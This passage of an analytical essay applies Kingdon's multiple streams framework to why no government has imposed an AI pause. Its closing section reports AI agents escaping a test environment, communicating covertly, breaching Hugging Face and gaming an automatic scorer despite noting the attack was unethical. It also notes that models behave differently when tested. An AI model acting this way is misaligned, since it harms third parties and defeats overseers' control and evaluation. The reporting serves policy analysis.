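# The missing policy window for an AI pause: a multiple-streams analysis

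## The multiple streams framework and what an AI pause means

An AI pause is a temporary, government-imposed halt to the development of AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. No government had imposed one by early December 2026, although unease about AI was widespread, leaders of AI companies had themselves called for a slower pace, and several pause proposals were in circulation. Some of these proposals descended from the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Political scientists have long studied cases like this, in which widespread concern and a proposed remedy do not lead to a change in the law. One of their most widely used tools is the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.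 Kingdon argued that major policy change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together in a short period that he called a policy window.

### Origins in the garbage can model

Kingdon wanted to explain why the US federal government takes up some subjects and leaves others alone. In the textbook account, officials notice a problem, then civil servants work out the options, then officials pick the best one. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), Kingdon treated these as separate activities that can happen in any order. A solution often has to exist before anyone in power cares about the problem, because attention tends to move elsewhere before anyone could draft a major law from scratch.

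Kingdon took the idea from Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 proposed a "garbage can" model of how organisations make choices. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis list six features of the organisations it describes: ambiguity, time pressure, unclear preferences, a poor grasp of how the organisation turns effort into results, members who come and go, and independent streams of activity. A meeting in such an organisation is like a garbage can. People throw in whatever problems they have, along with favourite solutions, which Cohen, March and Olsen described as "looking for issues to which they might be an answer". The decision depends on what is in the can that day.

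In this literature, ambiguity means that people can understand the same subject in several ways. Cairney and Zahariadis distinguish it from uncertainty, which is a lack of information, and more information may not settle which understanding prevails. Their example is tobacco, which over five decades has been seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product that adults may choose, and as an epidemic. AI is at least as open to rival descriptions. People can see it as an industry, a military asset, a threat to jobs or a danger to everyone alive, and a halt to development looks sensible under only some of those descriptions.

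### The problem stream

Governments tolerate many bad conditions without treating them as problems to solve. The problem stream is the process by which some of these conditions come to be seen as government's responsibility. Kingdon identified indicators, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events as the three things that drive this process.

An indicator draws attention mainly by changing. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that an unemployment rate of 10 per cent makes no news where it is always that high, but a jump from 6 to 10 per cent does. Feedback is what officials learn about how earlier policies worked, and it needs interpreting. People who agreed that President Johnson's war on poverty had failed could still disagree about whether it had too little money, faced too hard a task, or showed that government itself was the problem. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls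 people who specialise in this sort of interpretation problem brokers. *Alive and Kicking at 40*, by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, describes them as people who frame a condition as a public problem and work to make policymakers accept that frame. They need not have a remedy, so a scientist who warns about advanced AI without backing any particular law fits the description.

Kingdon also noticed that even a major event may not get lasting attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Cairney and Zahariadis take from his work the idea that policymakers may pay sustained attention to a problem only once they know a solution exists. The two usual explanations for the lack of a pause are that no disaster has forced governments to act and that nobody has a legally workable mechanism ready. If officials ignore dangers they think they can do nothing about, the lack of a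 mechanism would also weaken the effect of any disaster, so the two explanations would be hard to test separately.

### The policy stream and the survival tests

The policy stream moves more slowly than attention does. It consists of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts who draft proposals, criticise each other's drafts and drop most of them. They circulate papers, hold hearings, testify and meet over lunch. Kingdon compared the stream to a primeval soup in which ideas float around, combine and mutate. He called the gradual work of making an idea acceptable "softening", and it can take years.

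He gave five tests that a proposal has to pass to survive this process:

- Technical feasibility: would it work if a government carried it out?
- Fit with values: do the specialists in the field find it acceptable?
- Tolerable cost: can the government, and those who would bear the expense, live with the bill?
- Public acceptance: would the public, or the part of it that matters for this subject, go along?
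- Political receptivity: is there a reasonable chance that elected officials would take it up?

The feasibility of a pause depends largely on whether a regulator could tell that a company was breaking the rule. One common way to define the rule is with a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rule applies. A halt might need little public spending, but companies and their investors could lose a very large amount of income, so a proposal that looks cheap to a treasury could look ruinous to the firms lobbying against it. Cairney and Zahariadis add that a proposal appeals more if a government can carry it out under current law than if it needs major legislation.

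The tests also make proposals more modest. Kingdon observed that worries about cost often leave a scaled-down version of the original idea. A pause can be scaled down to some extent: it can last three months instead of two years, or apply to four companies instead of forty. Past a certain point, though, only a duty to test or report remains, which may be worth having but doesn't halt AI development. Weakening proposals in this way could therefore lead to a good deal of AI law without ever leading to a pause.

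The tests come from American cases, and not all of them apply well in other countries. Cairney and Zahariadis discuss a study by Zhu (2008) of policymaking in China, where a politically acceptable proposal that the bureaucracy could not handle by routine drew strong outside attention from government, which helped change established rules. In Kingdon's account of Washington, a proposal this technically infeasible would normally have failed. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a pause that looks unworkable must fail everywhere.

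### The politics stream

The politics stream consists of elections, changes of office-holders, pressure from organised interests and what Kingdon called the national mood. He thought that in many cases only a new government or a changed balance of power in Congress gives policymakers a reason to act. Established interests can resist newcomers for a long time, although some politicians enjoy taking on such interests.

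Kingdon used "national mood" to mean the climate of opinion as politicians and the people around them perceive it, which may differ from what a survey finds. Some later scholars measure it with polls, while Zahariadis treats it as a collective emotion, such as fear, and thinks it mainly works by ruling options out. Under either Kingdon's or Zahariadis's definition, a poll in favour of a pause does not by itself show that the national mood favours one. The poll becomes evidence of mood when legislators start acting as though their voters cared about a pause, for instance by answering questions about it in campaigns or signing on to bills.

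The balance within this stream is different outside the United States. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg note that in parliamentary systems, parties matter more than the national mood or interest groups, and party experts also help draft proposals. In autocracies, the leader dominates. A pause could therefore require quite different political conditions in London, Beijing and Washington.

### Windows, coupling and policy entrepreneurs

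According to Zohlnhöfer in *Multiple Streams and Policy Change*, a policy window opens when people come to see a problem as urgent (the problem stream) or when there is a political change, such as a new government or a shift in opinion (the politics stream). Some windows open on a schedule, as with elections and annual budgets, while others open unexpectedly after a disaster or an assassination. Cairney and Zahariadis add that windows differ in size and duration. Participants know roughly how long a budget round will last, but nobody knows how long a catastrophe will hold attention, so every interested group rushes to get its own subject onto the agenda first. The attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention to airport security, national defence and civil liberties together. Hurricane Katrina did the same for poverty, race, ecological damage and the state of federal emergency management. An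 AI disaster would presumably also raise several issues at once, and supporters of a pause would have to compete with advocates of liability rules, licensing, export controls and more defence spending.

Kingdon calls the joining of a problem, a proposal and political support "coupling." How it happens depends on which stream the window opened in. After an accident, officials look for a solution to the problem, whereas the winners of an election often arrive with solutions and look for problems that would justify them.

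Coupling depends on policy entrepreneurs, people or groups that put time, money or reputation into getting a proposal adopted. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney and Zahariadis expect successful entrepreneurs to be persistent, have access to the centres of power and hold coalitions together. One known tactic is to cut a large reform into small steps so that no single step provokes a fight, which Signé (2026) calls salami tactics in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. An AI pause is poorly suited to this tactic because even the first step would have to stop somebody from doing something.

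Signé also cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who describe the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs". On their account, these firms influence every stream at once by drawing attention to some AI issues at the expense of others, offering their own platforms as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research. If they are right, the companies that a pause would bind also help decide what counts as the problem, and Kingdon's assumption that the streams develop largely independently holds less well for AI than for the subjects he studied.

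Policy windows often close before anyone uses them. A summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists several reasons they close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people conclude that the effort is making no progress, or no single alternative emerges.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises and disasters but also a powerful symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, argues that this was too broad (Birkland 2018). He had already proposed a stricter definition in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, which draws on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues 2021) quotes that definition in full.

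The event must be sudden, unlike a condition that worsens over months, and relatively rare, since people stop reacting to things that happen every week. It must be something people can reasonably define as harmful or as revealing the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify. The actual or potential harm must fall on a definable area or "community of interest", which can include groups without a shared location, such as the customers of one company. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time, because officials who hear first can prepare an explanation before anyone asks for one.

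Birkland uses the term *potential* focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention an event will draw, and many events that meet the definition change no policy.

DeLeo and colleagues applied the definition to COVID-19, which many commentators had called a focusing event, and concluded that it did not fit. Experts had expected a pandemic, it did not arrive suddenly in Birkland's sense, and it was not confined to one place. It nevertheless had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the American press. They also admit that no bright line separates focusing events from indicators. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, case numbers rose so fast that they worked much like a sudden shock. An event that does not meet the definition can still get attention, but the attention probably comes by another route, and one should not expect it to behave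 as it does after an oil spill.

People who work on AI risk often speak of a "warning shot", an AI incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. The idea overlaps with Birkland's potential focusing event but doesn't specify who learns of the incident or when. If a company found an alarming result in its own tests and described it months later in a technical document, the result could be a warning shot, but it would not be a potential focusing event.

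### Agenda windows and decision windows

Kingdon's book is about agendas, meaning the subjects to which officials pay serious attention. A subject that has their attention may still be far from becoming law. *Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) adds a second round of coupling to cover the step from attention to law.

An agenda window is a period in which a subject can win serious government attention and policy entrepreneurs try to attach a proposal to a problem. If they succeed, the proposal still has to pass through a decision window, a later period in which a government can adopt a specific measure. At this stage, what Zohlnhöfer and Herweg call political entrepreneurs take over. These are ministers, legislators and others in leadership positions who did not necessarily think of the idea but are persuaded by it and seek a majority for it. They use concessions,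 package deals and manipulation to win over or get round anyone who can block the measure. Party numbers and formal vetoes, which have little place in Kingdon's original account, matter a great deal in the decision window. In the United States, a pause that needed a new statute would have to pass both chambers of Congress and then either get the president's signature or survive a veto.

Accounts differ on what passes from one window to the other. In the 2015 model, an agenda window yields a worked-out proposal. Signé describes a revision by Øvald (2024), who found that the window yields only a policy commitment, a promise to act whose content is still to be negotiated. The revision matters for any sweeping demand, because a government might publicly commit to "slowing down" AI and then, through ordinary bargaining over the terms, pass a measure that does not slow it down.

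### Five kinds of halt

Campaigners, journalists and companies use "pause" for measures that differ widely in who imposes the halt, what it stops and how it ends.

| Measure | Who imposes it | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pause | A government | Development of AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power | On a set date, or when the government lifts it |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | A government, or several by treaty | Development of AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks | Only by repeal |
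| Conditional halt | A government | Development or release of a system that meets a stated trigger, such as a failed safety test | When the developer meets the stated condition |
| Voluntary pause | A company | Whatever work the company chooses | When the company chooses |
| Data-centre moratorium | A national, state or local government | Construction of new data centres | On a set date, or when new planning rules are ready |

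A ban on superintelligence is in one respect milder than a pause, because companies could keep improving their systems up to the forbidden line. But it is hard to say where that line is before somebody has crossed it. A conditional halt may be law for years without stopping anyone, so it is easier to pass, but passing it is also weaker evidence that a government is prepared to halt development. Conditional halts and pauses are not always distinct, since a pause that ends only when scientists agree on adequate safeguards is also conditional, and may in practice last forever.

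Data-centre moratoriums are the measure most easily mistaken for an AI pause. They can slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power, but companies can keep training models in existing data centres. Residents may also support a moratorium because of electricity bills, water use or noise, without any view on whether advanced AI is dangerous. In Kingdon's terms, a moratorium adopted for those reasons addresses a different problem from the dangers of AI, and a county that adopts one has not necessarily moved closer to an AI pause.

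A voluntary pause by a company can affect public policy but is not itself public policy. It might show officials that a halt is technically possible and that the company survives it. It might also make the problem look fixed, which is one way a policy window closes. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company resumes work before legislators lose interest.

### The charge that the framework cannot be tested

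The most serious complaint about Kingdon's framework is that it can explain any outcome after the fact. Paul Sabatier, who edited a standard collection of theories of the policy process, was among those who complained that it doesn't clearly specify what a window is. In Cairney and Zahariadis's summary, windows appear in the analysis like a *deus ex machina*. An analyst can see that a law passed and conclude that a window must have been open. The large literature on the framework has helped less than one might expect. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 journal articles applying it between 2000 and 2022, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis quote an earlier review which found that analysts used the same terms without sharing definitions.

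The complaint is more serious when the task is to explain why something did not happen. It is nearly circular to infer from the lack of a pause that no window was open, and no poll, incident or bill could count against that inference.

Defenders reply that scholars have since specified hypotheses and ways to measure the concepts. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's central hypothesis is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Cairney and Zahariadis offer five hypotheses that are more detailed. For example, they expect that an issue will more easily become a problem when an indicator of something people value changes suddenly, and that policymakers will be more receptive to proposals that their own party "owns", that suit the national mood and that powerful interest groups do not strongly oppose. An analyst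 can check such claims without knowing the outcome.

This answers only part of the criticism. The hypotheses are about likelihood, so one country's failure to adopt one policy cannot refute them, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg concede that careless scholars can still use the framework to tell stories. In 2026, Signé still listed measurement among its recognised weaknesses. For a single case like the AI pause, the framework is better for identifying where a proposal stopped than for proving why. Even identifying where it stopped requires the analyst to define what would count as a window before checking whether a pause passed.

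### Telling a missing window from an open or blocked one

A window for a pause is *missing* if neither the problem stream nor the politics stream has produced an occasion on which officials treat a halt as a real option. The signs would be that committees with jurisdiction hold no hearings on a halt, no ministry or White House office drafts one, and party leaders can avoid taking a position without political consequences. A window can be missing even when polls show widespread worry. A bill with a handful of sponsors and no hearing doesn't show that a window exists either, because any legislator can introduce a bill.

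Evidence of an open agenda window would be a datable change, such as an incident or an election, followed soon afterwards by serious attention to a halt from people who control the legislative timetable or hold executive power. Attention to AI in general is not enough. If the hearings after an incident are all about child safety or competition with China, a window has opened for those subjects but perhaps not for a pause. An open decision window has clearer signs: a definite text, leaders counting votes for it, and bargaining over its terms.

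*Blocked* is the easiest label to misuse, since supporters of any failed proposal tend to believe that somebody blocked it. It should require evidence that an agenda window had opened, that a usable text existed, and that an identifiable person or body then stopped it by a particular act, such as a committee chair refusing a vote, a chamber voting the text down or a president vetoing it. A credible veto threat would also count if there is evidence that legislators dropped the text because of it.

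Evidence against the framework itself would include a government imposing a pause with no proposal prepared in advance and nobody promoting it. It would also include a series of cases in several countries where officials never took up a proposal that had passed Kingdon's tests, even though a window had opened and a capable entrepreneur was pushing it.

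## How AI risk competes with other problems for government attention

Officials face far more problems than they have time to deal with. They are unlikely to consider halting AI development unless enough of them see advanced AI as a danger that government should handle. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) was an early attempt to apply Kingdon's framework to catastrophic AI risk. It gives three conditions for a public problem: people must find the situation intolerable, government must be able to do something about it, and people must generally accept that it is government's business. A disaster can bring this about quickly, but many problems reach the agenda without one.

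### Indicators of loss-of-control risk

Loss of control is the danger that most directly supports a pause. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. It is hard to measure largely because it is hypothetical. A statistical office can count deaths or unemployed people, but analysts of loss of control have to count warning signs and debate how well those signs predict it.

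The assessment with the broadest official backing is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. It belongs to a series commissioned by the countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in England. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed, with full discretion over the content. The report is a yearly review of the science rather than a statistic. It contains no specific policy recommendations, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026).

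According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, the experts found that current systems lacked the capabilities required for loss-of-control scenarios but were steadily improving in areas that contribute to autonomous operation, and a minister could quote either finding. The experts' report also came out in February 2026, months before the Hugging Face incident that summer, and because it is published yearly, it cannot reflect a change like that until the next edition.

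Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a measure closer to a single headline number. They adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual behavioural drift. These feed into a scale from 0 to 5, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in products that people use, or several studies with consistent findings. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

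The authors decline to say which level the world is at, which is a little odd because they also write that all seven indicators have already appeared in production deployments. That would seem to rule out levels 0 and 1. The criteria for the higher levels are loose. Two indicators in the same system can be enough for level 3, even if nobody has been harmed. Two careful analysts could therefore publish different levels from the same evidence, and a think tank has no authority to settle the disagreement.

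An unemployment rate works as a political signal because a public body publishes it on a schedule, its definition rarely changes, and voters know people who have lost their jobs. Loss of control over AI has no equivalent measure. The International AI Safety Report's press release, carried by the Australian news agency AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), warned that models can alter their behaviour according to context, which complicates safety testing. If bad behaviour in tests fell by half, the models might have become safer, or only better at recognising tests. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a research topic.

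There are measures of AI capabilities that people can follow over time. The research organisation METR, for example, measures the ability of AI systems to complete long tasks. But people who think of AI mainly as an industry see a jump in capability as good news. In 2019, Perry and Uuk suggested that specialists draw up a list of politically salient measures of AI risk. Seven years later there are more measures, but none that a legislator could cite in a speech without explaining it first.

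### Feedback on existing policy

The United States had little federal policy on frontier AI to evaluate, so feedback in 2026 came mostly from voluntary and informal arrangements, and legislators drew different lessons from it. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that the Trump administration was already testing advanced AI informally. He approved, and wanted to put "a little more process around it". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought that government had left too much to the industry, and called for strong federal standards and independent testing.

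Hawley's lesson leads to a testing law, and Cantwell's leads to a stricter one. Feedback of this kind tends to produce fixes to existing arrangements, and a pause would be a much larger step.

### Rival definitions of the AI problem

How officials define a problem can determine how much the remedy costs. Perry and Uuk give the example of disabled people who cannot use public transport. Officials who treat this as a transport problem might buy special vans, but if they treat it as a civil rights problem, they have to refit the buses and subways at much greater cost. The term "AI problem" covers at least five different worries, and most of them do not lead to a pause.

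| What people take the problem to be | Remedies it suggests | Bearing on an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Safety tests, shutdown powers, a ban or a halt | The most direct argument for one |
| Lost jobs | Retraining, income support, redistributive taxes | Weak, because employers could keep using existing systems |
| Electricity bills | Rules on who pays for new power supply, limits on data centres | Supports a halt to construction, but not necessarily to AI development |
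| Children's safety | Age checks, restrictions on chatbots, liability for harm | Weak, because children already use the products in question |
| Competition with China | Research funding, export controls, faster construction | An argument against one, unless China also stops |

Even legislators who worry about loss of control mostly chose remedies other than a pause. The Florida public broadcaster WLRN described the main bills in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The Frontier Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Only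 the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

These bills rest on different beliefs about when the danger arises. A kill switch makes sense if engineers can build a dangerous system, notice it misbehaving and turn it off in time. A pause makes more sense if nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely, or if the warning might come too late. A legislator can therefore take loss of control seriously and still see no reason for a pause.

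The other worries also attract attention more easily. Perry and Uuk thought that few "publics", the political science term for groups with more than a passing interest in an issue, would form around AI risk, because the danger seemed remote, abstract and uncertain. Zahariadis's checklist for predicting which issues reach the agenda, as summarised by Signé, includes "proximity", meaning how directly a problem affects decision-makers. Legislators pay electricity bills and many have children, but few have directly experienced an AI system escaping its operator's control.

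Groups with different worries can still join forces. On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. A coalition like this can raise general concern about AI, but it may have trouble staying together once someone has to specify what should stop.

### Federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020

US officials tended to define AI in economic terms well before the current debate. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed on AI.gov as key strategic documents. Most came from the executive branch, and they included strategies, technical reports and requests for information. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, indicators and frames they contained. He called material about economic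 growth, geopolitics and technical progress "traditional", and material about social and ethical harm "transformative".

About 84 per cent of the indicators in the documents were traditional, as were nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events, a term used here more loosely than Birkland uses it. Innovation was the dominant frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. To an official who defines the problem that way, a pause makes it worse by delaying those benefits.

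Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, but often in introductions and mission statements, and often as a means to something else, such as winning enough public trust for people to adopt the technology. More than half of the mentions of solutions concerned cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or workforce training. Schiff suggests that the more sweeping ethical measures may have clashed with prevailing American values, and that officials may have doubted that some of the others were technically feasible. Both explanations match Kingdon's tests for proposals.

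Schiff did all the labelling himself, so the study has no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. The documents leave out congressional hearings and private lobbying, and the period ends two years before the release of ChatGPT. Loss of control was not a separate category. The closest categories were "safety" and "value alignment", while most of the ethical material concerned matters such as privacy, bias and inequality. Schiff classed expert concerns as traditional, although he notes that the well-known warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear. The study is useful for seeing where federal attention started, but it cannot show where attention stood in 2026.

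### Whether Congress follows public attention

Public concern might shift the official definition over time. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to find messages about innovation, ethics and international competition. He then ran a regression for each pair of groups to see whether one group's weekly attention predicted the other's. A time-series model accounted for trends and carry-over between weeks.

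In a week when public messages about AI were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22 per cent more about AI than their weekly average. The effect in the other direction was only about 2 per cent. The public's apparent effect on Congress was 20 per cent for messages about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition, but the last two figures were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second model, which included all three groups at once and looked for delayed effects, gave broadly the same pattern.

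If this still holds, people who post about AI's dangers have less influence on Congress than people who post about its economic promise. But the evidence is weaker than the main finding suggests. Members of Congress posted roughly two messages a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and 13 per cent is not very far from 20. People who use #AI are also unlikely to be representative of voters, and Schiff warns that outside events could have influenced both groups at the same time. He also notes that his data predate the rise of "AI safety" as a popular frame of its own.

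Over the same three years, the share of Congress's posts about AI that concerned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the share of the public's rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Something other than public posts was evidently influencing Congress. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023) points to one possible influence. It reports an experiment in which Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, sending some of them a story or expert information about AI policy. Compared with a control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, and an ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Engaging with an email is a much smaller step than sponsoring a bill, but the result suggests that legislators will listen to ethical concerns when an organised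 group brings them directly, as policy entrepreneurs do.

### What legislators said in 2026

By September 2026, some members of Congress from both parties treated the risk from advanced AI as real, although people who want a pause sometimes say that government still does not recognise it as a problem. A year earlier, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that defined a "loss-of-control scenario" and included systems that subvert oversight or shutdown. In July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, publicly disagreed with the president for calling the danger a hoax, but he wanted the industry to take the lead on regulation.

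The Republican leaders who controlled the timetable were less persuaded. On 15 September, three days after the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge over China. Johnson's remarks included mild forms of all three arguments that Perry and Uuk had listed as ways opponents keep a subject off the agenda: that the problem does not exist, that it is not government's job, and that the remedy would do harm.

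In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, said nothing was ready for a vote and cited other priorities. Several senators said members did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their party's policy lunch that day. The House had only that week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections.

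This snapshot covers a few days when AI was unusually prominent in the news. Still, members of Congress mostly disagreed about how serious the danger was and whether it required federal action. They were no longer debating whether it was worth discussing.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Sceptics can question the risk of losing control of AI without believing that AI is harmless. They can cite the International AI Safety Report, which concluded in early 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They can also point out that much of the evidence for this risk comes from experiments that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that analysts sometimes define loss of control too broadly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for instance, count AI coding assistants that write insecure code as a sign of loss-of-control risk, although human programmers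 also write insecure code. An indicator that includes ordinary software defects will rise as more people use AI, whether or not anyone is losing control of it.

The drawbacks of a pause are easier to see. Patients and workers would wait longer for whatever benefits the next systems bring, and a rival country might catch up. If nobody can measure the risk well, nobody can tell whether a pause has reduced it or when it would be safe to end the pause. On this view, a government should start with audits and shutdown powers, which it could tighten later if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

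Supporters of a pause can reply that poor measurement is not evidence of low risk. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority, and they warn that dangerous systems may already be widely used by level 4 on their scale. But the 5 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, and governments could prioritise the risk without pausing AI development. The warning about timing is stronger because it challenges the sceptics' assumption that governments will be able to tighten the rules once the evidence arrives. The sceptics' complaint about contrived experiments also loses force if similar behaviour appears outside the laboratory, as it appeared to in the Hugging Face incident.

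## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 were focusing events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". Whether it could also have opened a policy window depends partly on what sort of event it was, and research on older disasters suggests which features matter.

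### What Birkland found about disasters

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He reported that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that they could also lead interest groups to mobilise. Some groups then tried to expand the issue while others tried to contain it. The outcome varied with the kind of event and with who was active in the field.

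Attention was therefore much easier to get than new policy. Policy was more likely to change when people could see the harm and an organised community was ready to use the event. Oil spills met both conditions, because photographs of oiled seabirds made the harm obvious and environmental groups already had demands. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Earthquakes brought in engineers and seismologists with proposals for safer buildings, but hurricanes had no comparable lobby for prevention. Nuclear accidents had organised groups on both sides, but radiation is invisible, so they could dispute whether an accident had hurt anyone.

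DeLeo and colleagues add qualifications from later research. Windows tend to open as experience of the same problem accumulates, including experience in neighbouring places, rather than after a single event. In very divided fields, an event can draw plenty of attention but lead to little legislation. Their example is school shootings, after which each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other's. A new law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it, because many such laws just send more money to existing institutions.

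### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. It had reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, and some found ways to leave each other messages in a shared software system and to reach the internet. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

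The behaviour had started earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage in the shared system. Staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. One team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs.

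At OpenAI's request, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) gives a lower figure of 533, but Wijk and colleagues use that number for the agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90 per cent of which joined in.

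The damage was small compared with the scale of the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or interrupted its services.

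OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. In its August account, OpenAI names cheating by looking up solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and his co-authors think that most of the agents already had answers, obtained by a shortcut, and attacked mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept them. They base this on the models' written reasoning as they worked. Agents often recognised in that reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it anyway. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

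Looking up answers is a familiar form of cheating, and an official might reasonably blame it on a badly designed test. Trying to deceive the system that judges a model's work is closer to what people fear from loss of control. However, the agents in this case were trying to fool software, and the investigators saw no sign that the tampering with records was aimed at humans.

This account may be incomplete. The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also hadn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Journalists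 can inspect an oil spill themselves, but nearly all the evidence about the agents' reasoning was in the records of the company responsible.

### How the news came out

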